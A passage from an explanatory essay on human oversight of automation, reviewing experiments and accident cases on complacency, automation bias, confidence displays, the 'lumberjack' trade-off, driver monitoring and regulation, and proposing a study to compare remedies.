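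A second person may help more if they have a separate source of information or the job of questioning the first person's conclusion. The crew experiments don't rule that out.

Variable-priority training is more promising in theory. Trainees practise several tasks at once while the instructor keeps changing which one matters most, so that they learn to shift their attention deliberately. Researchers who tested it as a remedy for complacency found only a trend towards better monitoring, which could be due to chance. Making operators accountable has had mixed results.

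### Experiencing failures in training

People seem to learn more from experiencing an automation failure than from being warned about one. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, later excluding one who ignored the instructions. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, identified the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to respond to two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many they had caught.

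The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Only warned | Warned, and experienced missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of information looked up per minute when the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
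| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The difference on the first missed alarm is large, but the group was so small that it comes to roughly eight people against two. By the second missed alarm, the students who had only been warned had experienced a real one, and they did almost as well as the others. The training therefore helped mainly by giving people their first surprise in a classroom, which matters a great deal in jobs where the first missed failure can kill someone.

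But the training did not help students catch the wrong diagnosis. Students in both groups looked up about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse. People who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly, although still incompletely, and did no extra checking when the aid was silent. Trainees apparently learn to distrust only the function that failed.

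An employer who relies on this method must therefore include every important kind of failure in the training, which is impossible for failures that nobody has foreseen or that a manufacturer has not disclosed. For example, no airline could have rehearsed an MCAS failure before the first 737 MAX crash.

More checking isn't always enough. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to prove it wrong. They needed help interpreting the readings.

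The experiment also doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, because the students trained and were tested on the same day. A nurse or pilot may work with a reliable system for years after a course. In the driving simulator described earlier, people stopped their extra monitoring as soon as the failure was over. Automation whose reliability varied did keep people watchful in the 1993 experiment, but it wouldn't make sense for an employer to make equipment less reliable for that reason. Harmless test failures at irregular intervals might have a similar effect.

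### Telling the operator when to doubt the aid

Operators can't tell from an aid's overall reliability which of its recommendations to distrust. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display meant to solve this problem. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half were told only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also saw a continually updated estimate of the aid's confidence in its own performance.

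The pilots with the updated estimate had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they were better at judging the aid's accuracy. This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because the participants were professionals and the researchers measured stalls as well as opinions.

Displaying an aid's confidence can help operators choose which recommendations to check. Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and the operator has time to check 20. Checking 20 at random would catch two errors on average. If the aid reports low confidence in 20 recommendations that include eight of the errors, the operator can catch all eight by checking those 20 instead. The other two errors become harder to catch because the aid presented them with high confidence. If the aid's confidence is unrelated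 to its accuracy, the operator would still catch only two on average and might feel much safer than before. A hospital should therefore ask for evidence that an AI adviser's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Designers can also have an aid describe the situation and leave the decision to the operator. In an earlier icing experiment, Sarter and a colleague had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had a display that gave commands. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots using them did worse than pilots without an aid, and the commands did more harm than the descriptions.

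However, later researchers failed to reproduce the advantage of the descriptive display. In another experiment, people supervising a simulated plant showed complacency and automation bias with all three aids, from the least automated to the most. A display that only describes the situation may be safer, but this evidence is too weak to support a general rule.

### Giving the automation less to do

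The comparison between describing and commanding is part of a wider argument about how much to automate. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, summarises the trade-off with the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The more of a task automation takes over, the better the results while it works and the worse people cope when it fails. Wickens and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies supported both parts of this "lumberjack" effect. The harm was most likely when automation chose the action as well as analysing the information.

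Wickens illustrates the effect with a simulated robot arm like those astronauts use. Volunteers steered it by hand, steered it with the help of an orange line showing the best path, or watched an autopilot follow the line. After several hours without a fault, the system received wrong coordinates on the seventh trial, and the line led into a table. The autopilot had been the fastest and most accurate until then, but its users coped worst with the failure. On normal trials, people who steered along the line had done better than those who steered without it, and the failure did little extra harm to their performance.

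Using less automation therefore usually means accepting worse results on ordinary days. Suppose the autopilot saves one minute per job compared with the orange line, and a failure under autopilot does extra damage equivalent to 500 minutes of work. The autopilot is then worth having only if it fails less often than about once in 500 jobs.

A better display might avoid this trade-off. Wickens describes experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a period without errors, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft too close to another. Half of the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft's altitudes from the side, so they could see this conflict for themselves. The display made the failure much less damaging and slightly improved results when the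 aid was right. Wickens adds that the full experiment "remains to be done", because these tests did not include a failure of a less automated aid.

Some researchers doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to real work at all. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning reported the study described earlier, in which nuclear operators did not show the trade-off, and concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

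Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections ("DOA" stands for degree of automation):

- The equipment that failed was a pressure relief valve in the plant, while the automated aid went on working.
- The measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, rather than what those readings were.
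- The operators' own ratings of how far automation left them out of touch agreed with the model.
- With eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed a real difference.
- It did not measure performance when nothing was wrong, so it could not test both halves of the trade-off.

The first objection is the strongest, because the model is about what happens when the automation fails. An aid can be very useful for dealing with a broken valve and still leave people helpless when the aid itself breaks. But a designer also has to know which kind of failure is more common. If valves fail a hundred times as often as the aid, the study's result could matter more to safety than the laboratory results.

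Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their sceptical conclusion in their response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for real work settings. That seems right, because their meta-analysis included few studies of real operators in complex jobs, as they acknowledge, and the nuclear study was not originally designed to test their model.

### Cameras and alerts

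Driver-monitoring systems measure inattention and interrupt it. Crashes, including those after Tesla's recall, can reveal a weakness in such a system, but they can't show how many crashes it prevented.

The San Antonio crash suggests one improvement, a timer that adds up all the time the driver spends looking away instead of restarting at each glance at the road. Such a timer would have been harder to satisfy. If it had allowed a total of 10 seconds of looking away in any 30, it would have warned him again before the crash, though he might not have looked up.

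A stricter system also interrupts more people who are driving safely, and they may silence it, as operators have done with other false alarms. Strauch mentions a 1987 passenger train accident that killed 16 people after operators had silenced an alarm. Cameras are also limited because a driver can watch the road while thinking about something else.

A fair test would randomly assign drivers to different alert rules and record their glances for several months, including just after they take over from the automation. This could show whether the alerts keep drivers watching the road or whether drivers mainly learn how to avoid the next alert.

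### What organisations and regulators can change

The evidence for training and displays comes mostly from controlled experiments, though usually with a few dozen people in a simulator. The evidence for changes to organisations and regulation is mainly accident reports, before-and-after comparisons and argument.

The evidence for reducing an operator's workload is stronger than the evidence for extra practice or reminders, which leave the workload unchanged. In a 1993 experiment, volunteers who had only the engine gauges to watch caught nearly every fault, so taking tasks away can work very well under controlled conditions. The experimenters were studying attention, but their result supports an organisational remedy because managers decide how many tasks an operator has. The result doesn't establish how many patients one hospital nurse can monitor, and an operator with too little to do may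 become bored.

Confidential incident reporting, such as the voluntary, non-punitive NASA system that MITRE describes, has a less direct effect, because a report can prevent failures only if someone acts on it. The number of reports is also a poor measure of success, since it can rise when more things go wrong or when people trust the system more.

Regulators could also certify the operator and the machine together, using joint tests like those Morey and her colleagues want developers to run. People still disagree about whether requiring such tests would reduce harm. The tests would have to last long enough for operators to get used to the system, because an hour of use is too short for them to become complacent.

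The case for independent oversight is based mainly on what happened without it, as in Arizona before the Uber crash. Comparing crashes in states that required permits for automated test cars with crashes in states that did not could mislead, because companies chose where to test and may have taken their least cautious programmes to the states with the fewest rules.

Aviation has the most encouraging record. US regulators required airliners to carry ground-proximity warnings from 1974, and later systems warned pilots of terrain further ahead, storms and other aircraft. Strauch credits such systems with a large part in reducing accidents. He notes that in 1983, two or three major air accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. When he wrote in 2017, the last fatal crash of a commercial jet there had been in 2013. He also credits more reliable equipment, better procedures, closer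 oversight and better training. Because all of these changed over the same decades, we can't tell from the fall in accidents how much each contributed.

### Why similar errors recur

Despite this progress, crews have repeated some errors almost exactly. Strauch compares three landings in which the pilots left the airspeed to an automatic throttle and did not notice that it was wrong:

| Accident | Speed the pilots had selected | What happened |
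|---|---|---|
| New York, 1984 | 155 knots | The aircraft was about 30 knots too fast and ran off the runway |
| Amsterdam, 2009 | 144 knots | The speed fell to 107 knots and the aircraft crashed, killing nine people |
| San Francisco, 2013 | 132 knots | The aircraft was about 20 knots too slow and hit the edge of the runway, killing three people |

The automatic throttle malfunctioned in the first two accidents. In the third, it worked as designed and stopped controlling the speed after the pilot reduced thrust by hand. Neither the pilots nor their instructors knew it could do this. Repairing the faulty throttles would not have prevented the third accident, and a general instruction to watch the airspeed had not prevented the second.

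*The Automation-by-Expertise-by-Training Interaction* (Strauch, 2017) explains that automated systems offer more functions than operators need, and that their displays can make it harder to follow what the system is doing. Training programmes don't have the time or money to teach all these functions, so operators have to learn many of them on the job. The tribute to Bainbridge adds that training costs money and earns none, so companies have little incentive to provide more than regulators require. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration observed that in many cases pilots "train themselves during unsupervised line operations", meaning ordinary flights.

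In Strauch's example from the sea, this injured people even though an operator noticed the problem. The captain of a cruise ship and his deputy entered the wrong sea conditions into an automatic steering system. When the ship began to wander, they raised the limit on how sharply it could turn, which silenced the alarms and made the steering worse. They then left the bridge to the second mate, who did not know about the settings. He switched the automation off, as operators often learn to do in an unfamiliar situation, but he made the turns even sharper when he steered by hand. The ship leaned 24 degrees and 298 people were hurt. Telling the second mate to be more vigilant would not have addressed the problem, because he was already watching and had taken over.

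The explanation makes designers, managers and regulators partly responsible for errors that look like the crew's. It also helps explain why lessons from accidents become less useful over time. An airline can train its pilots to avoid the last accident, but the next aircraft may have a function that behaves differently and that the training doesn't cover.

Three accidents in 30 years can't show that the industry has failed to learn. Strauch chose them because they were alike and does not report how many flights avoided the same error. If pilots became half as likely to make it on each flight while the number of flights with automatic throttles quadrupled, the number of errors would still double.

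### A study that would compare the remedies

Existing experiments can't rank the three kinds of remedy, because each used its own task, measure and participants. It would be unfair to compare an hour of extra practice with a display that took engineers years to develop. A better study would spend roughly the same amount on each remedy, test them all in the same job, and count the same failures.

Real failures are too rare for this. Suppose operators now miss half of all failures, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a remedy that reduces this share to 40%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of failures they need in each group is roughly

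*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. With 0.5 and 0.4, this comes to about 385. If a system fails once in 5,000 hours, each group would have to work for about 1.9 million hours.

Researchers would therefore have to plant failures, with a safeguard that stops each one before it does harm. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags. But a planted failure also trains the operator, as it did the students who missed their first alarm. Researchers should therefore plant only one failure per operator, after several months of normal work, so that the test doesn't become a remedy itself. That would require at least 385 operators with each remedy and as many without it, and more in practice, because people at the same workplace share habits.

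The researchers should assign whole hospitals or shipping companies at random, since a manager can't easily reduce one nurse's workload without changing her colleague's. They could also test the remedies in combination. Training, a new display and a lighter workload can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, and every workplace provides evidence on all three. This could show whether the effect of one remedy depends on another. For example, training in how to check an aid may help only clinicians who have time to check it.

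The main result would be the share of planted failures that operators caught in time to prevent harm. The researchers would also have to measure how often operators rejected correct advice and how much work they left undone, because a remedy could raise that share just by making operators slow and suspicious.

Strauch suggests observational and ethnographic research, in which researchers spend time with operators at work, because it is hard to bring realistic equipment and representative operators into a laboratory. That would be a sensible first stage, since researchers who had watched a ward or a ship's bridge for some weeks would know which checks people actually make, and so which failures to plant.
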